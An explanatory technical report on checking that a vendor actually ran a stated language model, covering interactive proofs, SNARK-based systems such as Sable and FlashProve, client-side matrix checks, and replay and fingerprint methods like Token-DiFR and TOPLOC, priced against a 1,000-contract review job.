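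The honest prover already has every value from running the calculation, so it can go through each layer's operations one by one. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) contrasts the polynomial time this takes with the exponential time of plain sumcheck. For S operations in L layers on n inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's is n times a polynomial in L and log S. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) restates these bounds, which require wiring regular enough for a program with very little memory to describe it.

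#### Why this suits neural networks

A neural network is already a layered calculation, with few layers relative to its number of operations. Its matrix products suit sumcheck because each entry is a sum of products, and a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. Freivalds' test can also check a matrix product, but only if the delegator holds the resulting matrix, and a large model produces a great many intermediate matrices. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies GKR to transformers, the usual design of language models, stresses that the verifier never has to build the intermediate layers. For steps that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the prover usually shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

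Rounding is a harder problem because sumcheck, like Freivalds' test, compares exact numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) solves this by replacing the model with one that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. The vendor then has to serve that version, which does not always produce the same words as the original.

Das and colleagues instead adapt GKR itself to approximate arithmetic. Their verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claim is within a small distance of the exact output, and very probably rejects any claim beyond a larger distance. It guarantees nothing for claims between those distances. The number of extra digits that suffices for this guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so it is larger for deep networks.

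### From a conversation to a single short proof

A delegator rarely wants to exchange messages with a vendor for every answer, and it may want to show the proof to someone else later. Cryptographers therefore turn the exchange into a single proof file in two steps.

At the end of GKR, the verifier has to evaluate a polynomial that encodes the input at a random point, and for a language model the input includes billions of weights. The prover therefore commits to the weights beforehand. When it learns the random point, it sends the polynomial's value there, with a short proof that the value fits the commitment. Polynomial commitments are designed for this purpose. An ordinary Merkle path would reveal only one stored number, but the value at a random point depends on all of them. In one family of polynomial commitments, the prover encodes the data with redundancy and builds a Merkle tree over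 the encoded version, which the verifier tests at random positions.

The second step, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, removes the verifier's messages. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. In the small example, it would hash the claim 11 and the message 5X + 3 to get a number between 0 and 96. Anyone can recompute the hashes later and check the whole exchange. If the prover alters its first message to suit a challenge, the challenge changes too.

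But a cheating prover can now retry in private until the hash produces a challenge that lets its false claim pass. With a field of 97 numbers, it needs about fifty attempts to get the false sum of 12 accepted. Sable therefore draws its challenges from fields with at least 2^124 elements. Solberg puts the soundness error per round at 2^−103, which takes into account a computing puzzle that adds work to each attempt. A cheater would need about 10^31 hash computations.

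These steps weaken the guarantee from a proof to an "argument", because a prover with enough computing power could now find a convincing proof of a false claim. The security analysis also treats the hash function as a "random oracle", an idealised function with perfectly random outputs. This idealisation can fail. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* constructs signature and encryption schemes, designed to demonstrate the problem, that are secure under the idealisation but insecure in the real world.

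Cryptographers call the result a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means the proof is short compared with the computation, but it can still be a large file. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens, Sable's trace has about 6 × 10^11 numbers, which would fill more than two terabytes. Its proofs take between 106 and 477 mebibytes. With further steps, a proof can also hide the weights.

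### From complexity theory to working systems

The first results showed what is possible in principle. Using sumcheck, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, meaning that interactive proofs exist for exactly those yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's length, even if it needs exponential time. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), proofs with two provers who cannot talk to each other let a verifier check a computation of T steps in time that grows only with a power of log T, plus roughly the time to read the input. The PCP theorem then showed that one can rewrite any certificate so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols.

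Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali used such proofs to build short arguments in the 1990s. The prover commits to the long rewritten proof and opens only the symbols the verifier asks for. Micali used a hash function to choose those symbols. These constructions were far too slow to use. Thaler estimates that naive implementations would have taken the prover trillions of years, even on very short computations.

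"Interactive Proofs for Muggles" (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) introduced a protocol, known as GKR, in which an honest prover does not need unlimited computing power. Later researchers reduced the prover's running time to be proportional to that of the original computation. Blockchain companies put such systems into daily use so that many computers could check a result that one computer produced.

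### Where the prover's overhead comes from

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one still takes far more than the calculation itself. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) attribute much of the difference to arithmetic. AI chips multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers very quickly, while many proof systems use field elements of about 256 bits. Multiplying two of these elements by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of 32-bit pieces, plus the work of reducing the result. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which are faster but leave little room for large values. Just as 111 and 14 count as equal modulo 97, two different results can count as equal modulo a 31-bit prime. Solberg's prover therefore also has to show that every intermediate result is small enough to avoid this.

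Intermediate values add to the computing resources a proof requires, because the prover has to account for each one, while an ordinary server discards them as it goes. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one step of fine-tuning (further training) for a 7-billion-parameter model. It allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because it handles one layer at a time.

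The prover also has to commit to much of this data, which means encoding and hashing it or running it through even slower cryptographic operations. For a polynomial with 2^28 coefficients, about a gigabyte of data, committing and proving took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. Xia and colleagues found that no single step dominates the work in every case. In their fine-tuning measurements, the work of opening the commitment to the fixed weights stayed nearly constant as inputs grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values increased. Longer inputs therefore spread the work of opening the commitment over more tokens.

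Whether a proof is affordable for the 1,000 contracts depends on the overhead. If proving takes 50 times as much computation as running the model, and the vendor charges for it at the same rate, the proof adds about $800 to the $16 job. At 1,000 times, it adds $16,000, which is more than the human reviewer charges. Reported overheads for language models range from 41 times for Sable to roughly 1,000 times for one fine-tuning system.

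### Models that prove their own answers

In the systems above, separate software proves that a model ran. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train the model itself to prove that its answer is right, so the delegator can check the answer. They define a model's verifiability as the probability that, on a random input, it convinces a fixed verifier of its answer. The verifier's soundness doesn't depend on the training, so a badly trained model fails to prove true answers but cannot get false ones accepted more often than the soundness error allows.

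Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so none is larger than 53. No pair can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so the soundness error is 0.

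| Training of a model with 6.3 million parameters | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model was right about 99 times in 100 but could prove only 60 of those answers. A delegator that accepts only proved answers would have to recompute the rest or ask again. Training on intermediate steps closed most of this gap. However, the task is tiny, and any computer can find the divisor in microseconds. The proof is a certificate sent in a single message, and the method needs a separately trained model for each task.

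Shu and colleagues tested whether general-purpose agents can act as provers without special training. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, includes 40 tasks that require several rounds of messages with a verifier. All the claims are true, so every failure is the prover's fault. Over three runs, GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed an average of 21.0 of the 40 tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra, from the same family, completed 9.3. In some failed runs, the agent had found the right method but mishandled the exchange with the verifier. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's score from 9 to 14, and a strategy for the particular problem raised it to 22. So when an agent writes its own proofs, a rejection is weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

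### The computation must be written down exactly

All these protocols require a precise description of what the prover had to compute. A vendor can prove that this model, with these weights, this contract and this random seed, produces the answer "no", but not that the contract gives the owner no right to terminate, because nobody has written down a function that takes a contract and returns the legally correct answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a long legal contract as its example of work whose correctness depends on human judgment, which classical interactive proofs cannot handle. Interactive proofs can be extended to computations that consult an oracle, such as a human expert, but only under further assumptions. The owner of the 1,000 contracts can therefore check only that the model was run as specified.

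## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced the answer

A vendor can combine commitments, sumcheck and hashed challenges to prove that a committed language model, given a particular prompt and random seed, produced an exact reply. A delegator can check the proof on an ordinary processor without having the model's weights. The proof establishes only that the model produced the reply, which may still be wrong.

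### How a vendor proves a reply

The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the public file. In Sable, the proof system Solberg built, the delegator also needs a hash of every constant outside the weights, such as tables and rounding rules. The delegator must not take the commitment or this hash from the vendor, because a vendor that supplies the hash can choose false tables and then prove the wrong calculation.

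The vendor also has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof requires a calculation with exactly one result. Ordinary servers round after each step, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order varies between chips and workloads, and if the rounding difference changes a single token, all the text after it can change.

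Suppose a layer multiplies the weights 0.37 and −0.11 by the inputs 1.3 and 0.6 and adds the products. Scaling the weights by 256 and the inputs by 64, then rounding, gives weights of 95 and −28 and inputs of 83 and 38. The whole-number sum is 95 × 83 − 28 × 38 = 6,821, and dividing by 256 × 64 gives 0.4163, close to the exact 0.415. Sable scales and rounds weights and inputs this way, keeping them between −127 and 127. The largest sum in its ordinary layers has 32,768 such products and stays below 537 million in magnitude. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, so two different sums are never equal modulo the prime.

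Sumcheck proves the matrix products, and table lookups cover steps such as exponentials. To see how a lookup proof works, suppose the table holds the single numbers 2, 3 and 5 instead of input-output pairs, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 5. It commits to the counts 2, 0 and 1, and the verifier tests this equation at a random Z:

1/(Z−2) + 1/(Z−2) + 1/(Z−5) = 2/(Z−2) + 0/(Z−3) + 1/(Z−5)

The left side has a term for each lookup, and the right side has a term for each table entry. If the prover had used 4, which is not in the table, no counts would make the two sides equal as functions, and they would agree at only a few values of Z. A prover could still escape detection by using the false value exactly 97 times, because adding 97 copies of 1/(Z−4) gives zero in arithmetic modulo 97. A request of 4,096 tokens needs about 108 billion lookups in Sable, far more than its prime, so Solberg splits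 them into 103 groups, each smaller than the prime and with its own counts.

The proof must also cover token sampling. If the model would answer "no" to a certain contract 5% of the time, a vendor that can choose the random seed can get a provable "no" in about 20 attempts. In Sable, the delegator sends a random number, and the seed is a hash of that number, the commitment, the prompt and the settings. The vendor can still refuse requests until it gets a seed it likes, so Solberg suggests that delegators count refusals.

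Once the reply exists, the prover can prove all of it in one pass. For a contract of 3,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the prover runs the model over the contract and the first 999 tokens of the answer, then proves that each answer token follows from the scores at the position before it. The delegator converts its own prompt into tokens, compares the commitment with the published one, and checks the proof against the prompt and the reply. If the vendor put hidden instructions in front of the prompt, the sequences do not match and the delegator rejects the proof.

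### Hiding the weights

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced a conversation that looks just as convincing by itself, without the prover's secret. The test for two different graphs in the previous section has this property for a verifier that follows the rules. That verifier already knows which graph it picked, so it learns nothing from the correct reply.

Plain sumcheck leaks information. In the earlier example, the prover's first message, 5X + 3, reveals partial sums of the polynomial g. To hide them, the prover can first commit to a random polynomial, such as h(x1, x2) = 40x1 + 9x2 + 20, and state that its values sum to 81 modulo 97. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, say 3, and the two run sumcheck on g + 3h, whose sum should be 11 + 3 × 81, or 60 modulo 97. The first message is now 51X + 53. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 60, as required, but because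 h is random, any other line that passes this test was equally likely. The random multiplier prevents the prover from cancelling a false sum for g with a false sum for h.

The commitment has to hide the weights too, and Sable's does not. Each proof opens every column of encoded weights at 153 random places out of about 4.2 million, and any half of the encoded data determines the rest. Solberg calculates that a customer could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 proofs, which nineteen jobs the size of the contract job would produce. This does not matter if a model's weights are already public, but a company with a secret model could not use Sable as it stands.

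### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to prove computations of this size. According to Xia and colleagues, it took 803 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU) to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A year later, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) presented a system that proves a pass of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes both as partial, because zkGPT covers a single token and zkLLM, according to the paper, covers only certain components. DeepProve's own system proves whole replies, at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. But the Gemma model has 270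 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as the model in the contract job.

In November 2026, proofs reached much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks, so the prover has to cover only about 16 billion parameters per token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one earlier proof existed for this model, and that it took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's prover takes about nine seconds for the same number.

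Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements. One H100, a common data-centre GPU, handles about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights takes the vendor about 39 minutes, once per model, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The limit exists because this commitment, unlike Sable's, hides the weights. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. Proving took about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving of the same model across the test runs, and 94 times when the ordinary server was under its heaviest load.

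The rate of 110 tokens per second applies to batches of 24 requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a rate of 17.41 tokens per second for a single request, so a full window takes about a minute. A full batch takes almost four minutes, so a delegator that needs each answer before its next step would wait longer for a cheaper proof.

The prover also processes these tokens, but it does not certify most of them as output. Solberg explains that a FlashProve proof checks one output token by default, the most likely one to follow the text in the window. At that rate, certifying a 1,000-token reply one token at a time could take up to two and a half hours of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but doesn't require each one to be the most likely. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the vendor cut short still passes. For the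 contracts, a vendor could therefore deliver "Yes, under clause 14.2" and drop the next sentence, which says that another clause suspends the right.

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. But the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are separate descriptions of the system, and Anthropic does not promise that they match. A person also has to read the Lean statements to find out what the team proved.

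The prover has not been formally proven correct. A bug in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, because soundness holds against every possible prover. A bug could still expose the weights, because hiding them depends on the prover.

### Sable

Solberg's Sable covers more of the reply but is not zero-knowledge. A single proof covers every generated token, any random sampling, and the stopping rule. The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on one GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour.

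| Work in one proof | Proving time | Cost per sequence | Proving time relative to Sable's own inference | Proof size | Check on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 6.4 cents | 50 times | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 4.4 cents | 45 times | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| One sequence of 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 28 cents | 41 times | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

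Proving four sequences together takes less computation than proving them separately because they share the work on the weights. One long sequence takes more computation than four short ones with the same total length because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so a sequence four times as long has about sixteen times as many pairs. A batched proof reveals parts of every sequence's trace to whoever checks it, so a vendor should not combine the requests of different customers.

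Solberg plans to make the proofs smaller and hide the weights by adding a second proof that a verifier would accept the first. So far, Solberg has built only the component for the hash function.

### Why the reported costs are hard to compare

Much of the difference between Sable's overhead of 41 to 50 times and FlashProve's 72 to 94 comes from the baseline. Solberg compares proving with Sable's own software for running the whole-number model, which is slower than a commercial server. Measured against SGLang, a widely used serving program, with 8-bit numbers, Sable's overhead for a 4,096-token request is about 90 times.

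Such ratios can be misleading. In another of Solberg's tests, proving takes only 17 times as long as ordinary inference for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses 8 of its 128 expert blocks for each token. The proof takes 84.7 seconds, almost as long as for Qwen2.5-32B. The ratio is low because ordinary inference takes about 5 seconds in Solberg's software, compared with 1.86 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B.

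The relative overhead of proving also depends on the length of the reply. Solberg's test requests had about 4,080 tokens of prompt and only 16 of output. Proving time depends on the total length and hardly at all on this split, but an ordinary server processes a prompt all at once and generates a reply one token at a time. At Solberg's 37.4 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token reply takes about 37 seconds, so proving for a single contract would take only two to three times as long as inference. A commercial vendor shares each generation step among many customers, so each reply uses much less server time and the relative overhead is larger.

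The systems also prove different things. FlashProve hides the weights and handles a model with about twelve times as many parameters as Sable's, but its window is 1,024 tokens, and by default it certifies only one token. Sable covers the whole reply, up to 16,384 tokens. FlashProve takes about as long per token and active parameter as Sable does with Qwen2.5-32B, although the two use different GPUs. Their security levels differ too. Opening more positions of a commitment lowers the soundness error but makes the proof longer, so a system with a less strict security target can look more efficient for that reason alone. Xia and colleagues give a similar warning about their table of published performance figures. Its fastest entry for a large model, 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, comes from a vendor's blog post.

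### What exactness costs in accuracy

On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher, which means that it gives the actual next token about 8% less probability on a geometric average. Solberg traces about a third of the gap to storing queries and keys in 8 bits, which the attention step uses to decide which earlier tokens matter. FlashProve's most likely token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

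The loss is smaller on complete tasks, because a different next token often changes only the wording. In Solberg's tests of two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Dividing the available precision better between queries and keys had already removed 53% of the perplexity gap in one of these models and 23% in the other, without making the proofs take more computation. Anthropic's team did not test FlashProve on complete tasks, so the effect on its answers is harder to judge.

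*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the rewriting by proving replies from unmodified servers, with their usual rounding and random sampling. In calibration on five models, the check rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix arithmetic. The largest model with a reported full proof has 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds on a GPU. The argument that this version hides the weights is still incomplete. Because the check accepts honest rounding, a dishonest vendor could also make some changes without being detected. Statistical checks of ordinary servers have the same problem.

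### The price for 1,000 contracts

Each contract and its answer come to about 4,000 tokens, which fits within Sable's 4,096-token test. Proving 1,000 such requests separately costs about $64. Sable's overheads of 41 to 50 times imply that the inference itself costs roughly $1.30 to $1.60 for the short replies in Solberg's tests. The delegator must also download about 141 gigabytes of proofs and use a little over five hours of processor time to check them. Proving the requests in batches of four reduces the cost to $44 and the download to about 63 gigabytes, but Sable requires all prompts in a batch to be the same length and all replies to be the same length.

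These prices apply to a 32-billion-parameter model. None of these systems has produced a proof for a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which the earlier estimate was $800 at 50 times overhead. FlashProve has come closest to that size, but a 3,000-token contract is almost three times as long as its context window.

Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model gets 3% of the contracts wrong, and the vendor might replace it with one that gets 10% wrong. The swap would add 70 wrong answers, costing $35,000 at $500 each. If the owner has no other check, a $64 proof pays for itself when the chance of a swap is higher than about 1 in 550. An $800 proof would need a chance above 1 in 44.

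But the whole-number version may cost far more in wrong answers than the proofs cost in computing. If it lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy on the contracts, as it might on MMLU, the owner would get 16 more wrong answers, at a cost of $8,000. The owner should therefore measure the error rate of the version the proofs will cover, since the published scores are for the original model, which is slightly different.

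### Letting the client check the matrix products

For an open-weight model, the delegator can avoid most of the prover's work by doing a small part of the computation itself. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Maverick*. The server computes the large matrix products, and the client checks them and carries out the remaining steps, such as attention and normalisation. The server does almost no extra work. The researchers tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, which shares its name but is otherwise unrelated.

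In its original form, Freivalds' test does not save the client any work here. When a model generates a token, it multiplies each weight matrix M by a single column x. To test the result y, the client would multiply a random row by M, which takes as much work as computing y. The client could do less work by checking only a few random entries of y, but if it checked 50 of 5,000 entries, it would miss a single wrong entry 99% of the time.

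Merbaum and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error in y over many entries of a longer, encoded column. For example, if one wrong entry changes a fifth of the encoded entries, 50 random checks all miss the change only about once in 70,000 times. Encoding the weight matrices takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't depend on the prompt, so someone can do it once and publish the result for anyone to verify. Because the client draws its random positions after the server has sent its results, the guarantee holds even against a server with unlimited computing power, which a SNARK's does not.

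In the mode that only verifies, the client sends its prompt, and the server runs the entire model and streams back the matrix products. The client repeats the steps between them, which take little compute, and checks the products either after each token or all at once at the end. Waiting until the end is faster, but the client then sees text that it has not yet checked.

Merbaum and colleagues tested this on a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU, both with a fast network connection. The laptop needs close to an hour to generate a 128-token reply when running Qwen3-32B locally. With the server's help, the two machines generated tokens 81 to 270 times faster than on their own. For Llama 4, which neither can run alone, the laptop reached 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. At these rates, generating the contract job's million output tokens would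 take the laptop between 19 and 40 hours and the desktop between 8 and 12, plus the time to read the contracts.

Accuracy falls only slightly, because the client returns to ordinary rounded numbers between products. Perplexity changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4. A second mode hides the prompt from the server by adding a random mask to everything the client sends. In this mode the client and server must exchange messages for every product, so it is practical only over very fast connections, such as those inside a data centre.

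This approach has drawbacks that a finished proof avoids. The weights must be public, and the client has to work through every token. The result of the client's check also wouldn't convince a third party, who would have no reason to trust that the client chose the positions at random. A vendor would have to offer the service, since an ordinary interface returns text but not matrix products.

### What a valid proof leaves open

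A valid proof does not show whether the committed model is good. With an open-weight model, the delegator can at least check that the commitment matches the file it tested.

With a closed model, the delegator cannot recompute the commitment, so it has to trust the vendor about which model the commitment represents. A vendor could commit to a cheap model, advertise it as an expensive one, and still prove every reply. The proofs do show that the model has not changed. An outside evaluator could therefore measure the accuracy of the model behind a commitment and publish the result, and customers could check that their own replies come from the same model. For the contracts, the owner could run the 200 test cases with known answers, require a proof for each, and accept later answers only if they are proved under the same commitment. The owner would then have measured the model's accuracy directly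 and would have little need to know its name.

A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the provider did as much computing as the model's size suggests, as Gong, Liu and Li pointed out in July 2026. The owner of the contracts loses nothing if the vendor finds a way to produce exactly the same text with less computation. A regulator would have more reason to worry, because Anthropic proposes using such proofs to confirm that a provider's chips are busy serving approved models.

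## Replay, fingerprints and trusted hardware

A delegator can have a trusted machine run the same model on the same input and compare the results, instead of asking the vendor for a proof. The machine might belong to an auditor or another vendor. This works with ordinary serving software, but the second run rarely produces the same text as the first.

### Why a second run gives different text

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using the same serving program each time. The software always picked the most likely token instead of sampling at random, but the runs still produced 80 different texts, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

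The order of the additions affects a rounded sum, and on a single machine that order can change with the server's load. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU that repeats one matrix product on the same data returns the same bits every time. But a server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size changes how the GPU's programs, called kernels, split a sum into blocks. Another customer's request can therefore change the last digits of the delegator's result. In a mixture-of-experts model, other requests can also affect which expert blocks handle a token.

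Deterministic kernels split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. A post on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that these kernels reduced the number of different texts to one but increased the time for a task from 26 seconds to 42. The serving program SGLang now offers such kernels. With them, a verifier that has the same type of GPU and the same software as the vendor can rerun the model once and require an exact match.

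Even with these kernels, outputs can differ across GPU types, serving programs, and ways of dividing a model among several GPUs. Most replays therefore have to tolerate some variation between honest runs.

### Replaying a finished reply

The verifier can feed the prompt and the vendor's reply into its own copy of the model and check whether each token fits the text before it, without generating a new reply. If rounding leads an honest vendor to a different token than the verifier would have chosen, this affects only that comparison, because the verifier continues from the token the vendor returned.

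Checking finished text is also faster than generating it. To generate text, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, and the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. When the whole text is known, the GPU can process all positions in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this makes checking three to five times faster than generating. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking takes about 1% of the resources that generating does. The estimates probably differ because a busy server shares each fetch among many customers, so checking in one pass saves less time.

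Replaying all 1,000 contracts with their answers means reading 4 million tokens. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's input price, this costs $8, half as much as the original job. The small agent must find a trusted party that has a copy of the model and will score a given text.

#### Token-DiFR

When the vendor samples tokens at random, an honest reply may contain unlikely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, handles this by fixing the randomness in advance. The vendor and the verifier share a random seed, from which both compute the same set of noise values, one for each possible token. They multiply the noise by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, add it to the model's scores, and pick the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked exactly as often as the model's probabilities require.

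Suppose the verifier's copy of the model gives "Yes", "No" and "Unclear" scores of 2.00, 1.40 and −1.00, and the seed gives noise of 0.10, 0.68 and 1.20. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.10, 2.08 and 0.20, so the verifier expects "Yes". If an honest vendor's rounding raises the score of "No" by 0.03, its total becomes 2.11 and the vendor returns "No". The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the verifier's totals for the expected and returned tokens, here 0.02. If the vendor had returned "Unclear", the score would be 1.90. A token that matches the verifier's choice scores 0.

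The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, it first runs the specified model on trusted machines and records how high the averages get when nothing is wrong.

In the tests, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched the verifier's choice. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty setup scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because false accusations are costly, they also calculated a version that counts only thresholds at which at most 1% of honest batches fail. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

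| Fault | AUC, 300 tokens | With at most 1% false alarms, 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.9993 | 0.9768 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit storage of attention data | 0.9218 | 0.5866 | 0.7177 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.4977 | 0.4975 | 0.4975 |

The method missed the wrong temperature because the honest runs used two GPU types, and the differences between them hid the small change. When the verifier and the vendor used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. One honest serving program differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit setup did, and the researchers excluded it from their main comparison. A delegator therefore has to decide which differences to accept before setting a threshold.

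If these results hold for much larger models, ten contract answers, or about 10,000 tokens, would be enough to detect the first three faults. Replaying those answers would cost about 8 cents. The number of answers to replay also depends on how often the vendor cheats, which the next section covers.

Token-DiFR is harder to fool than a simpler test that averages the probabilities the trusted model gives to the returned tokens. A vendor that has secretly switched to 4-bit weights can adjust the temperature until that average looks normal, but this doesn't work against Token-DiFR because the seed determines which tokens the vendor should have returned.

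An average over thousands of tokens gives little protection to any one contract. If a bribed vendor changed a single "Yes" to "No", the change would not stand out. In honest runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the verifier's own sampling settings would have excluded about 4 in every 10,000 tokens. At that rate, the contract job's million output tokens would include about 400 such tokens even if the vendor were honest. If the vendor replaced the whole reply, a replay would probably expose it, but only if the delegator chose that contract for replay.

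The vendor also has to accept a seed and disclose how its software samples. At temperature zero there is no random choice, so anyone with a copy of the model can test a vendor without its cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five services that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to that of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their deviation, so a large deviation does not prove that a vendor swapped the model. A vendor could also pass the test by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

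### Fingerprints of hidden states

Token-DiFR needs many tokens because a cheaper version of a model usually picks the same token as the original, and a matching token doesn't show how it was calculated. Even when the tokens match, the two versions have different hidden states, the lists of several thousand numbers from which they compute the scores. A vendor can compress these numbers and send them with its reply. The verifier then replays the text, computes its own hidden states and compares them with what the vendor sent.

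*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values of the final hidden state once every 32 tokens. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. In 2,000 test queries, the exponent, which gives a number's rough size, was identical in both runs for 99.5% of these values but for only 91.5% of all values. The vendor treats each value and its position in the list as a point and sends the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 megabytes for the answers in the contract job.

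With TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt and precision that they tried, without false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses subtle changes such as quantization. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the hidden state by a random matrix to reduce it to a few numbers. This roughly preserves distances, so hidden states that differ clearly usually still differ after the reduction. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. In the hardest comparison, where the vendor and the verifier had different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect 8-bit attention data, while TOPLOC needed 32.

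#### What fingerprints cannot show

Neither fingerprint shows that the model generated the text. A vendor can write any reply, run the promised model over it once and send the genuine fingerprints. A bribed vendor could get a false "No" accepted this way.

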